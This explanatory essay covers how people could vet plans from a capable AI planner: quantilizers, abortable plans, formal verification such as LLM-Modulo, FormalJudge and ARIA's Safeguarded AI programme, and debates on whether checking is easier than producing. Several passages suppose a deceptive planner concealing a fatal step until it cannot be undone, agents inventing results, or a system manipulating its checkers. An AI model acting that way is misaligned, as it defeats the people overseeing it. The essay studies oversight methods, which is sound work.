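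Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a *quantilizer*, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer starts from an ordinary distribution of plans, such as the plans people would write, each weighted by how likely they are to write it. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.01, it could draw 1,000 ordinary plans, keep the ten highest-scoring and pick one of them at random.

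The safety bound follows in two steps. Let p(a) be the probability of plan a in the ordinary distribution. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it picks each of them with probability p(a)/q, and it never picks the others. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

P(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

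Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary plan, even if nobody knows what the harm is or how to measure it. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would cause $1 billion of damage and the rest would cause none. The expected harm of an ordinary plan is then $1,000. With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most $100,000, because the chance of drawing the disastrous plan is at most 1 in 10,000, whereas a planner that maximises the score might choose it every time.

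The same argument applies to false passes. If one ordinary plan in 100,000 is bad in a way the checker would miss, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 submits such a plan at most once in 1,000 tries. This holds even if the checker doesn't improve.

The bound is only useful if ordinary plans do little harm on average. If people's own plans for a task carry a 2% chance of disaster, a bound of 100 times that gives no protection. The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes three choices, a particular combination of plans can become a million (100³) times as likely as it would ordinarily be. This matters if a disaster requires all three plans together, but not if their harms simply add up. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The harms of ordinary plans may then be large but balanced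 by benefits, and a quantilizer can multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on how the score is wrong. It holds if the score can overrate a plan by any amount but underrate it only to a limited degree. If both errors can be unlimited, plain imitation of people has the best guarantee.

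Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the score differed from the real aim. A one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and a system that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three. They were clearly better than imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and were somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. The guarantee applied in theory only to pinball. A quantilizer that learns from examples is only an approximation of the ideal one, and the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

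A smaller q gives better plans by the planner's score but allows more harm. No setting gives much access to ideas people wouldn't have had. If people would write a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 proposes it at most once in ten million. To propose such plans often, it would need a q so small that the bound on harm gives almost no protection. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A participant in a discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, considers it an open problem how to train one.

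### Plans that people can stop halfway

If the checker can't be sure that a plan is good, it can at least ask for one that people can abandon. A plan is *abortable* if, at any moment, people can switch to a second plan that leaves the world little changed. LessWrong's *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains that this depends on the combined effect of the abort plan and the part of the original plan already carried out.

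Switching off the planner doesn't make its plan abortable, just as it wouldn't stop the self-copying machines. Suppose the administrator switches off the planner when half the customers' accounts are on the new server. New orders are now arriving on two servers, neither of which has all the records. An abortable plan would keep the old server complete and up to date until the end, and include a tested command that sends all customers back to it. The command would also stop any helper programs the planner had started, along with any copies they had made of themselves.

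This makes the checker's job more manageable. The administrator can look for the steps after which the abort command no longer works, such as erasing the old disks, and ask the planner to put them last. Mistakes in the earlier steps then matter less, provided someone notices them before the last steps run. But a deceptive planner could keep anything from looking wrong until the disks are erased.

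An abortable plan also needs a sound definition of "little changed", so it has the same problems as impact penalties. For example, an abort plan that wiped every customer's memory of the move would leave fewer traces than one that sent them an apology. In ordinary use, keeping a plan abortable takes time and spare capacity, since the company has to run two servers for a while. But some tasks include a step that nobody can undo, such as demolishing a historic building, and then the checker has to waive the requirement at some step or abandon the task.

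### Would training teach the same limits?

Christiano proposes that the planner learn from people's rejections. If this worked, nobody would have to define "impact", so most of these methods would be unnecessary. He considers it an empirical question which limits would be hard to learn, and would find out by first setting everything up as a learning problem. He adds that hand-written rules have usually done worse than learning, and that future researchers will have better learning systems, so people today should work on problems that learning can't solve.

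Yudkowsky worries that nobody will be able to settle this question before it matters. If simple systems learn the limits badly, Christiano could reply that more capable ones will learn them well, and the world might end before anyone finds out whether he is right. If simple systems learn them perfectly, Yudkowsky would object that the test problems were too much like the training problems. He also thinks people are much less likely to survive if they rely on a system whose workings they don't understand, though he isn't against trying both approaches in parallel.

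Christiano's approach seems better for the server move. Administrators have rejected many plans that endangered a backup, and a planner could learn from those rejections to recognize dangers that no general measure of impact would pick out. With self-copying machines, there are no past rejections to learn from, and users who don't see the danger would teach the planner that the machines are fine. A penalty on large changes could still apply there, but only if it defines change correctly. The off-switch example, where the penalty was 1 instead of 250, is a reason to doubt that designers will get the definition right without testing, and they can only test on the kinds of task they already have.

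## Can a plan be proved safe?

A proof could show that a particular plan is good, whereas a quantilizer or an impact penalty only makes bad plans rarer. In automated planning, a branch of computer science, programs routinely prove that a plan reaches its goal without breaking any stated rule. They can do this because someone has first written down what each action requires and what it changes.

### A proof about a spray booth

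Suppose a garage wants to paint a car pink, and the car is already in the spray booth. The model records only three facts: whether the door is open, whether the booth contains fumes, and whether the car is pink. The planner can use four actions. Each has *preconditions*, which must hold before the action, and *effects*, which hold after it.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Close door | Door open | Door closed |
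| Spray | Door closed | Car pink, fumes in booth |
| Ventilate | Fumes in booth | No fumes in booth |
| Open door | Door closed | Door open |

At the start, the door is open, the air is clear and the car isn't pink. The specification has a goal (the car is pink and the door is open) and a rule that the door must never be open while there are fumes in the booth.

A validator such as VAL, a standard program for checking formal plans, doesn't need to know how the planner found its plan. It starts from the initial facts and takes the actions in order. For each one it checks the precondition, applies the effect and tests the rule, and after the last one it tests the goal. Here is what it computes for a plan with four steps:

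| After | Door | Fumes | Car pink | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Open | No | No | Yes |
| 1. Close door | Closed | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Spray | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Ventilate | Closed | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Open door | Open | No | Yes | Yes |

This plan passes. Without the ventilation step, the car would still end up pink and the door open, but the validator would reject the plan for opening the door while there were still fumes. A plan that began with spraying would fail at the first step, because spraying requires a closed door.

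A validator without bugs never passes a plan that should fail under its model, even if the planner is dishonest or submits 300 bad drafts.

Suppose the paint is poisonous and the fan blows the fumes into a playground next door. In the model, ventilating only clears the booth, so the proof is still correct even though the plan would poison children. The check even pushes the planner towards using the fan, since no plan can satisfy both the goal and the rule without it. The garage could add a fourth fact, "poison outside", make it an effect of ventilating and require that it never becomes true. The validator would then reject the plan, but the garage would have to anticipate the harm to add that fact.

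### Letting a language model propose the plans

Language models can draft plans from an ordinary request, but they make mistakes. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati proposes pairing them with sound external checkers, an arrangement he calls *LLM-Modulo*. The language model drafts a plan, the validator lists its errors, and the language model tries again. For example, if the plan leaves out the fan, the validator flags step 3 for opening the door while there are fumes.

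Because the validator rejects invalid drafts, a weak language model makes this process slower but doesn't make the accepted plan less reliable. If one draft in five is valid and the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one valid plan in ten drafts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

In tests that Kambhampati's group ran with GPT-4 in 2024, feedback from a sound checker improved the model's answers. Having the model criticise its own drafts without a validator often made the answers worse, although this approach is simpler because nobody has to write a formal model.

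More recent evidence also favours outside checks, though less starkly. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three rounds to revise their responses to a set of safety tests. With feedback from a formal checker, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 70.7% to 99.8%. Plain feedback from a language model lowered Claude's score, but feedback from a model that had seen worked examples raised it to 83.5%, and feedback from a model that reasoned step by step raised it to 85.5%. Formal feedback also raised the much weaker Qwen-14B from 34.3% to 74.2%, but Qwen-7B only from 30.8% to 49.4%. The agents saw the formal rules in the feedback, so these gains are evidence that precise criticism helps an agent follow stated rules, but not evidence about harms that no rule mentions.

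### What a guarantee would claim

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed extending this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the real world. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts: a mathematical world model, a mathematical specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the garage example, these parts are the table of actions, the goal with its rule, and the validator.

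Real outcomes are uncertain, so most guarantees would be limits on a probability. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme based on this approach, gives one form in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), which limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. For a plan π and a world model M, it can be written as

P_M(harm | π) − P_M(harm | do nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest added risk that people will accept. If a neighbour of the garage has a 3 in 10,000 chance of falling ill anyway and a 4 in 10,000 chance under the plan, the added risk is 1 in 10,000.

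Often nobody knows which model is right, so the verifier can require the limit to hold for every model in a set. If three models of the paint's toxicity give added risks of 0.1%, 0.4% and 2%, the lowest limit the verifier can guarantee is 2%.

A plan may also be a rule that runs indefinitely, which a verifier can't step through to the end. The verifier may be able to use a *certificate* instead, a short mathematical argument that covers every step at once. Suppose the booth's heater follows a rule that turns a temperature of x degrees into 0.9x + 2 + d a minute later, where d is an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1. If x is at most 40, the next temperature is at most 0.9 × 40 + 2 + 1 = 39. The same calculation applies at every step, so a booth that starts at or below 40 degrees stays at or below 40 forever.

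Certificates are often hard to find but easy to check. Ammann wants AI systems to search for them and a small, trusted program to check them. She hopes this will work even for a neural network that controls a power grid, for which no one could write a certificate by hand.

Dalrymple's earlier *open agency architecture* shows where such proofs would fit in a larger system. People and AI tools first build the world model and work out what the people affected want. A powerful planner then searches for a plan and a proof that the plan meets the resulting specification. The planner can't make an invalid proof valid by being deceptive. A separate stage carries out the plan.

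The architecture depends on several hopes. One is that people can build and understand a world model that covers enough of science for the task. Another is that a specification, a list of conditions people can understand, would rule out the worst outcomes while still leaving some plans possible. Dalrymple expects that if any of the hopes fails, people will find out before they deploy anything. That seems right if the planner can't find a proof. But when the playground is missing from the model, the planner easily finds one, and the garage gets no warning.

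### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this work through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme began in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, its first director, also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

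The early applications were similar to the plans discussed here. Nine teams received funding in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Grid operators had avoided the learning method the team proposed because it had no safety guarantees.

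The programme has since moved away from such plans. In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a second round of physical applications but let existing projects finish. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

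Most of the new applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A "red team" also uses AI tools to attack the products that AI has verified, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. This is a good test of a proof's assumptions, because attackers can exploit anything that the proof's model of the system left out.

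Software is a sensible place to start because its rules are unusually exact. An earlier American programme used formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, on real vehicles such as a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks. But a proof about a helicopter's software doesn't cover a decision about where to fly. The current programme ends in 2027, and Dalrymple doubts that complete guarantees will arrive in time. In January 2026 he recommended working on ways to control AI systems and limit the damage they do, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

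### Turning a request into a formula

Someone still has to turn what people want into formulas, and few users can do this themselves. Zhou and colleagues have language models write the formulas. Their system, FormalJudge, checks the record of what an AI agent has already done. The same method could check a proposed plan if forecasts replaced the recorded results.

Their example is the request "Book Paris trip. Budget $800. If flying, hotel must start on arrival day." The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that begins on 15 March. FormalJudge then works in four stages:

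1. A language model breaks the request into small factual questions, such as whether the trip includes a flight.
2. A program reads prices, dates and other structured data directly from the record, and a language model answers the remaining questions.
3. The system writes the facts and requirements in Dafny, a language for verified programs.
4. Z3, an automatic solver, tests whether all the requirements hold together.

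The booking meets the budget rule, because 750 ≤ 800, but breaks the date rule, because the hotel stay begins a day before the traveller arrives. FormalJudge therefore marks the booking as unsafe.

But the user asked for a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival, and the example's formula only requires that the stay doesn't start earlier. A stay beginning on 18 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. Z3 can't find this mistake because it has only the formula, not the user's request.

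Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on three collections of tasks. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases in which an agent may use tools harmfully. VitaBench has 400 everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. Deceivers has 200 tasks in which an agent may invent a result when it can't do the work. The table shows the accuracy of three methods, averaged over seven AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model in each method.

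| Tasks | Language model judges directly | Language model writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge reports an average improvement of 16.6% over language-model judges, slightly less than the averages above suggest. On Deceivers, it was over 90% accurate on agents with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), even with a judge of only 7 billion. Direct judges were 78–85% accurate on the smallest agents but only 62–71% accurate on the largest.

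"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority verdict of three other AI models, which judged each record three times. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the three, so a mistake it shared with the others would have counted as a correct answer. Even by this measure, FormalJudge was wrong about a quarter of the time on two of the three collections.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from formal proof. Once the prices and dates are filled in, an ordinary Python program can also show that 750 is less than 800. FormalJudge's advantage over Python may come mostly from asking the language model smaller questions. Zhou and colleagues argue that ignoring the agent's explanations makes FormalJudge immune to persuasion. That is true of the solver, but a language model still reads parts of the record, and a convincing fake file could mislead the model.

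They trace most of the remaining errors to the two steps that depend on language models, choosing the requirements and extracting the facts. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the language model extracts each one correctly 99% of the time, independently, all ten are right only about 90% of the time.

### What if the model or the specification is wrong?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can adequately model the effects of the plans that matter most. No known equations predict how a new drug will affect every patient, or how a city will respond to a redesigned power grid. Dalrymple used to share some of this doubt but now finds it plausible that people can make good enough models. A model can be good enough if it gives a range that very likely contains the truth, much as an engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest plausible load without predicting each lorry.

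Wide ranges can make the verifier reject acceptable plans. If the paint's added risk is known only to lie between 0.1% and 2%, and the garage accepts at most 1%, the verifier has to reject the paint even though its true risk may be well below 1%. For drugs or social policy, the ranges might be so wide that no useful plan passes.

Even then, the truth may lie outside the range. Let δ be the probability that none of the verifier's models is adequate, and suppose that the proof limits the probability of harm to ε whenever one of them is. Then

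P(harm) ≤ (1 − δ)ε + δ ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the limit on the total risk is about 1%, and reducing ε to one in a billion would hardly change it. The garage can't determine δ from any proof, and it would do better to work on finding out what the model omits.

The specification can also be wrong, as the Paris example shows, and people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Judging the specification still has advantages over judging each plan directly, because a specification can be much shorter than the plans it covers, and people can reuse it and correct it over time. Dalrymple compares it to law, where explicit rules about what is forbidden have done much to reduce harm, although nobody can write down everything people value. Ammann wants tools that show users edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such a tool could show the traveller the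 booking for 18 March, which satisfies the formula, so that the traveller can judge whether it is acceptable. This works as long as the user recognises the problem.

People can disagree about a specification without any of them being mistaken. The garage's owner might accept a risk to the neighbours that the neighbours wouldn't. A verifier can prove that a plan stays below a limit, but people have to decide what the limit should be. Ammann includes research on how to make that decision fairly.

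Errors in the world model also have a partial remedy. A monitor can compare what happens with what the model predicted, and a backup controller can take over if they differ. This would catch paint that flakes after one winter when the model predicted it would last ten years. It would be less useful for protecting the playground, because everything inside the booth would go as predicted, and a monitor that checked only modelled facts would not stop the fan.

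### A limit on accurate and trusted systems

Mathematics itself puts some limits on what a checker can establish. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- It is *accurate*, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted*, meaning that some group of people assume it is accurate.
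- It is a *human-level reasoner*, meaning that whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Suppose a system A judges whether computer programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G itself. G then stops if A answers "never stops", and runs forever if A gives any other answer.

An accurate A can't answer "never stops", because G would then stop, or "stops", because G would then run forever. That leaves "don't know", after which G runs forever. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G never stops, which A can't report. The proof needs this assumption because an inaccurate A might answer "never stops" and make G stop.

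The argument carries over to planning, which Panigrahy and Sharan define as finding a series of moves from a start state to a goal state, or proving that there is none. In the planning version, each state is a snapshot of G as it runs, each move is one step of the program, and the goal is a snapshot in which G has stopped. A plan therefore exists only if G stops. People who trust A can prove that there is no plan, while A has to answer "don't know". In another version, there is a plan and people can find it, but a trusted, accurate A that always finishes can't.

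They extend the result to harmful behaviour. Imagine a plan that asks the checker whether the plan is harmless, and does harm only if the answer is yes. An accurate checker can't say yes. The plan therefore does no harm, and people who trust the checker can prove it. (This version assumes that the checker always finishes and does no harm by running.)

This limit is milder for vetting plans than it sounds. An accurate checker by definition never accepts a bad plan, so the theorem doesn't imply that any bad plans will be approved. It shows that the checker must leave some good plans unapproved, and the ones in the proof are very peculiar. The garage could refuse any plan that depends on the checker's verdict on that same plan. The limit doesn't affect the spray-booth validator, because it only steps a finite plan through a simple model, which it can always finish.

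Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They don't claim that people generally reason better than AI systems. But the limit is hard to remove completely. If developers build a new system that handles G correctly, someone can write a new program around that system. Allowing A to give rough probabilities doesn't help either, because A must still abstain on some program that stops with a probability of at least 99%. In finite problems, A may have to run for almost as many steps as there are states, even though a person who trusts A has a short proof.

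*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that an algorithm can certify a general AI system as it is at one moment, but that no algorithm can keep certifying it as it rewrites itself. Having another general AI system supervise it wouldn't help, because the supervisor would need certifying too. The claim is about handling every possible change, so a checker could still allow only the changes it can prove safe, though it would reject some good ones. For a plan to paint cars, the checker can forbid the planner to modify itself, or require it to stop and submit a new proposal first.

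## Is checking a plan easier than producing one?

The validator in the garage took only a moment to check a four-step plan, without any information about how the planner had found it. If checking were always so much easier than planning, a simple checker could supervise a far more capable planner. Researchers disagree about how often checking is that much easier, partly because checking a plan might take a hundredth of the work of producing it and still be more than people can manage.

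### What complexity theory establishes

Complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires, has exact results for plans like the one for the spray booth, which use a list of yes-or-no facts and actions that change them. Thirty such facts allow 2^30, or about a billion, possible situations, and a planner may have to search among them for a route to the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists is "PSPACE-complete", which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

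Validating a plan is much easier than producing one. With 30 facts, the validator compares at most 30 preconditions per step, so a plan with 1,000 steps takes at most 30,000 comparisons. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan, though some plans are very long.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, each smaller than the one below it. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move is easy to check, and a program can check them all in seconds. A person who checked one move per second for eight hours a day would need about 36 days and would probably overlook errors.

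A checker can avoid this work because the solution follows a rule. The rule for 20 discs is to move the top 19 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, then move the 19 on top of it. The largest disc never gets in the way, so if the rule works for 19 discs it works for 20, and it works for one. Someone who reads the rule can therefore approve a million moves in a minute. A million-step plan for a power grid may have no such pattern. The puzzle also doesn't require difficult planning, because anyone who knows the rule can write out the solution without searching for it.

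If plans are limited to a moderate length, deciding whether a working plan exists becomes NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these solutions are very hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

Validation becomes harder when nobody knows the exact starting situation. Suppose that 20 background programs may or may not be running when the company moves its files to the new server, and that some of the commands behave differently if they are. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible starting situations, and a plan that can't check which programs are running has to work in all of them. The checker can reject the plan after finding one situation where it fails, but has to rule out every such situation before approving it. This problem is "coNP-complete", and no known method solves it quickly in every case.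 If the plan fails in only one situation, testing 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The planner can sometimes make checking easier by choosing a different plan. For example, if the first command ensures that all 20 programs are stopped, the checker has only one situation to consider from then on.

Rules about how to do the work can also make validation harder. The company might require every command to belong to an approved procedure, such as "move a department", which consists of backing up, copying, comparing and switching over. If the plan is a list of 300 commands that mixes the work for 12 departments, the checker has to find out whether the commands can be sorted into complete procedures. Gregor Behnke, Daniel Höller and Susanne Biundo proved in 2015 that checking a plan against such a hierarchy of tasks is NP-complete. The planner can make the checker's job easy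 again by labelling each command with its procedure, because checking the labels is much simpler than working them out. Labelling takes the planner little extra work, so a checker could reasonably reject any plan without labels.

### Christiano and Wentworth on judging other people's work

Most tasks people would give a very capable planner have no formal model, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues from practical experience that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. He gave some examples in the discussion that followed. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Seeing that quantum mechanics explained the existing observations was much easier than inventing it. Checking that someone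 has built a good graphics chip is much easier than building one.

Unlike a chip, which its buyer can run, a plan can't be run before it is approved. Christiano thinks evaluating a chip's design is also almost certainly easier than producing one, but he says he has less first-hand experience of that. His evidence is weaker for evaluating designs, the case that matters most for vetting plans.

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar argument about AI safety research. If people can judge this research more easily than they can do it, AI systems could produce most of it while people review the results. People would then only need an AI system as good at this research as they are, and it could help them with the more capable systems that follow.

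John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) claims that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these flaws because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. For example, a chair and a screen may both seem fine in the shop but force him to hold his head at an awkward angle, and he only finds out when his neck hurts.

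His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, and warm outside air comes in through gaps in the building to replace it. The customer feels cold air coming from the front and is satisfied. Someone who knew to ask where the replacement air comes from would see the problem immediately, but knowing which question to ask is most of the expertise.

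Wentworth also gives two examples from work. In the first, 100 people each build one part of a product that fails if any part is wrong. If each person has a 99% chance of getting their part right, the product works only 37% of the time, and when it fails, it is hard to tell whose part caused the failure. In the second, a company pays a contractor to write software. Stating formally what the program should do, so that a tool can verify it, may take as much work as writing the program. One commenter adds that people writing their own code can stick to techniques they understand, while people checking someone else's code have to deal with whatever techniques the author used.

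Several readers objected that this misses Christiano's point. They argue that a buyer who can't find every flaw in a water bottle can still tell that it doesn't leak, and would find it far harder to make a better one. They are right that bad chairs don't show that making a chair is easier than judging one. But even if checking is easier than producing, it may still not be reliable enough. Wentworth replies that a single property is enough to cause a disaster if safety depends on it and people can't verify it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving its users, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" still matches ours in unfamiliar situations.

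This seems the stronger argument for vetting plans. A shopper who gets an inferior air conditioner loses a little money, and most of what they bought still works. But a plan with 399 harmless effects and one fatal one is a bad plan. Some hard-to-check plans are more dangerous than others. If a step confuses the checker, the checker can reject it or ask for a simpler version. The danger comes when the checker has overlooked something but feels sure.

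For example, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood pointed out an error in 1890. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kempe's method recolours chains of countries to free a colour for the last one. If that country has five neighbours, the method may need to recolour two chains. Either change works alone, but making both can give two neighbouring countries the same colour. The method does prove that five colours are enough.

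Experts had read Kempe's proof carefully, in a field with exact rules, and nobody had tried to deceive them, yet the error went unnoticed for eleven years. This is good evidence that checking can fail even in favourable conditions. But Heawood found the error without being able to prove the theorem himself, and a correct proof took almost a century, until 1976, with the help of a computer. Kempe's case therefore supports both Christiano's claim that checking is easier and Wentworth's claim that it isn't easy enough.

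Dishonesty makes checking a plan harder relative to producing one. Christiano accepts that someone could build hardware that only looks useful, but he thinks this is much harder than building useful hardware. He also thinks recognising a good argument against such hardware would be even easier than building useful hardware. Others in the discussion doubted this for fraud, espionage and hacking, where finding a lie can take more work than doing the job oneself.

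### Is any useful plan checkable?

Yudkowsky goes further than Wentworth. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay that MIRI also publishes, he argues that no plan could be both checkable by people and powerful enough for the purpose he cares about most, which is to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He calls an action that achieves this "pivotal". His argument runs roughly as follows:

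1. The planner is better than people in the field where it works, so it considers options that they wouldn't and foresees consequences that they can't.
2. A plan acts on the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting it whether the results will be good.
3. A plan that people couldn't have made relies on something they don't know, if only the fact that these actions lead to the result they want.
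4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.

He compares the checker to someone in the thirteenth century who receives a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody had discovered yet.

A checker only has to judge the plan that a capable planner proposes, even though people can't review every option it considers. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer in an afternoon, without knowing how he found it or which other numbers he tried. The planner's larger search therefore doesn't prevent checking when the result contains everything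 the checker needs.

Yudkowsky's second premise is that real plans aren't like this, because their success depends on the world. That seems right, but people can often test whether something achieves its purpose without understanding it. The thirteenth-century reader could have built the air conditioner and felt the cold air. Testing for side effects is much harder. From about 1930, many refrigerators used chemicals called CFCs, which manufacturers preferred because they weren't flammable or poisonous. CFCs passed every test of their purpose for more than 40 years before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had concealed this effect, but the people checking refrigerators had no reason to look for it in the upper atmosphere.

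The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people may be able to confirm a fact they didn't know once somebody points it out. If a planner proposed treating infections with an extract from a mould, doctors who had never thought of this could test it on a dish of bacteria. Even in the air conditioner example, people lacked knowledge more than ability. People in the thirteenth century were presumably as intelligent as people today, and students now learn how refrigeration works in a few lessons. A planner could teach its checkers the science behind its plan, and they could test the lessons with experiments as they went.

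This may not scale to a planner that relies on thousands of new facts, or on ideas too complicated for any person to learn. It also takes time, and a deceptive planner could leave out the one lesson that would make people object. Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't guarantee they had understood all the effects of a plan made by an equally intelligent person who was trying to fool them. But the fourth point, as he states it, is about *all* the results of a plan, and a checker might not need to understand them all. For example, it might be able to confirm that a plan can't release anything that copies itself without knowing many of the plan's harmless effects.

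A checker could also reject every plan it doesn't understand. When someone suggested this in another online discussion, a defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that he knew of no design that would save the world and that people could verify in a reasonable time if a superintelligent system was trying to manipulate them. He expected the first developers to have between three months and five years before a less careful project caused a disaster. He therefore concedes that checkable plans exist, and the remaining disagreement is over whether they are useful enough.

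The conclusion depends on what people need the plans for. Christiano thinks that looking for a single pivotal act is misguided, because AI systems can reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as safety research and convincing demonstrations of risk. Each of a thousand modest plans would be far easier to check than one plan to change the world, although the checker would have a thousand chances to make a mistake. If the checker missed a serious flaw in about one of them, people could probably repair it, provided each plan was small enough. Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive for a single enormous plan that nobody can test or undo, but it doesn't show that checking is useless for smaller ones.

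### Which kinds of work people can judge

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks where human judgement has worked well in the past and distinguishes three kinds of work.

Some fields measure progress with a number, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Anyone can see whether the number has improved, although an AI system may improve it by cheating. In "normal science", which includes most of physics and biology, people have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and how to interpret its results. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record here because they can run more experiments and check the mathematics. He puts a lot of alignment research in this category, including experiments on whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.

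"Conceptual" work has neither kind of support. His main examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting. People assess a claim by thinking and arguing about it, and they may never learn whether it was right. Experts in these fields disagree widely and for a long time, which suggests their judgement is less reliable. Some safety research is also conceptual, including work on overall strategies and arguments that a whole system is safe.

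A single plan can contain all three. Suppose a planner proposes a programme to reduce malaria with genetically modified mosquitoes. A laboratory can measure how many offspring the mosquitoes have. Ecologists can study what eats them and run trials in enclosed areas. But people can mostly just argue about whether the programme would make governments more willing to release other modified animals in 30 years. If a checker reports a single level of confidence in the whole plan, readers may not see which part is least certain.

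Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Readers of a physics textbook can check some of the equations, but they also rely on knowing that it was written by professors who were trying to get it right. People usually have this kind of evidence about their colleagues, so their success in judging colleagues' research comes only partly from reading it. They may have much less of this evidence about an AI system, in which case the same paper would deserve a more careful reading.

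He is fairly optimistic about matching the best human experts, as long as the system isn't plotting against its users. He is more worried about much stronger systems. A large team of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even if they divided up the task, and physicists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman work. He suggests automating the experimental research first and using it to test methods of evaluation, so that people have better tools for the conceptual work.

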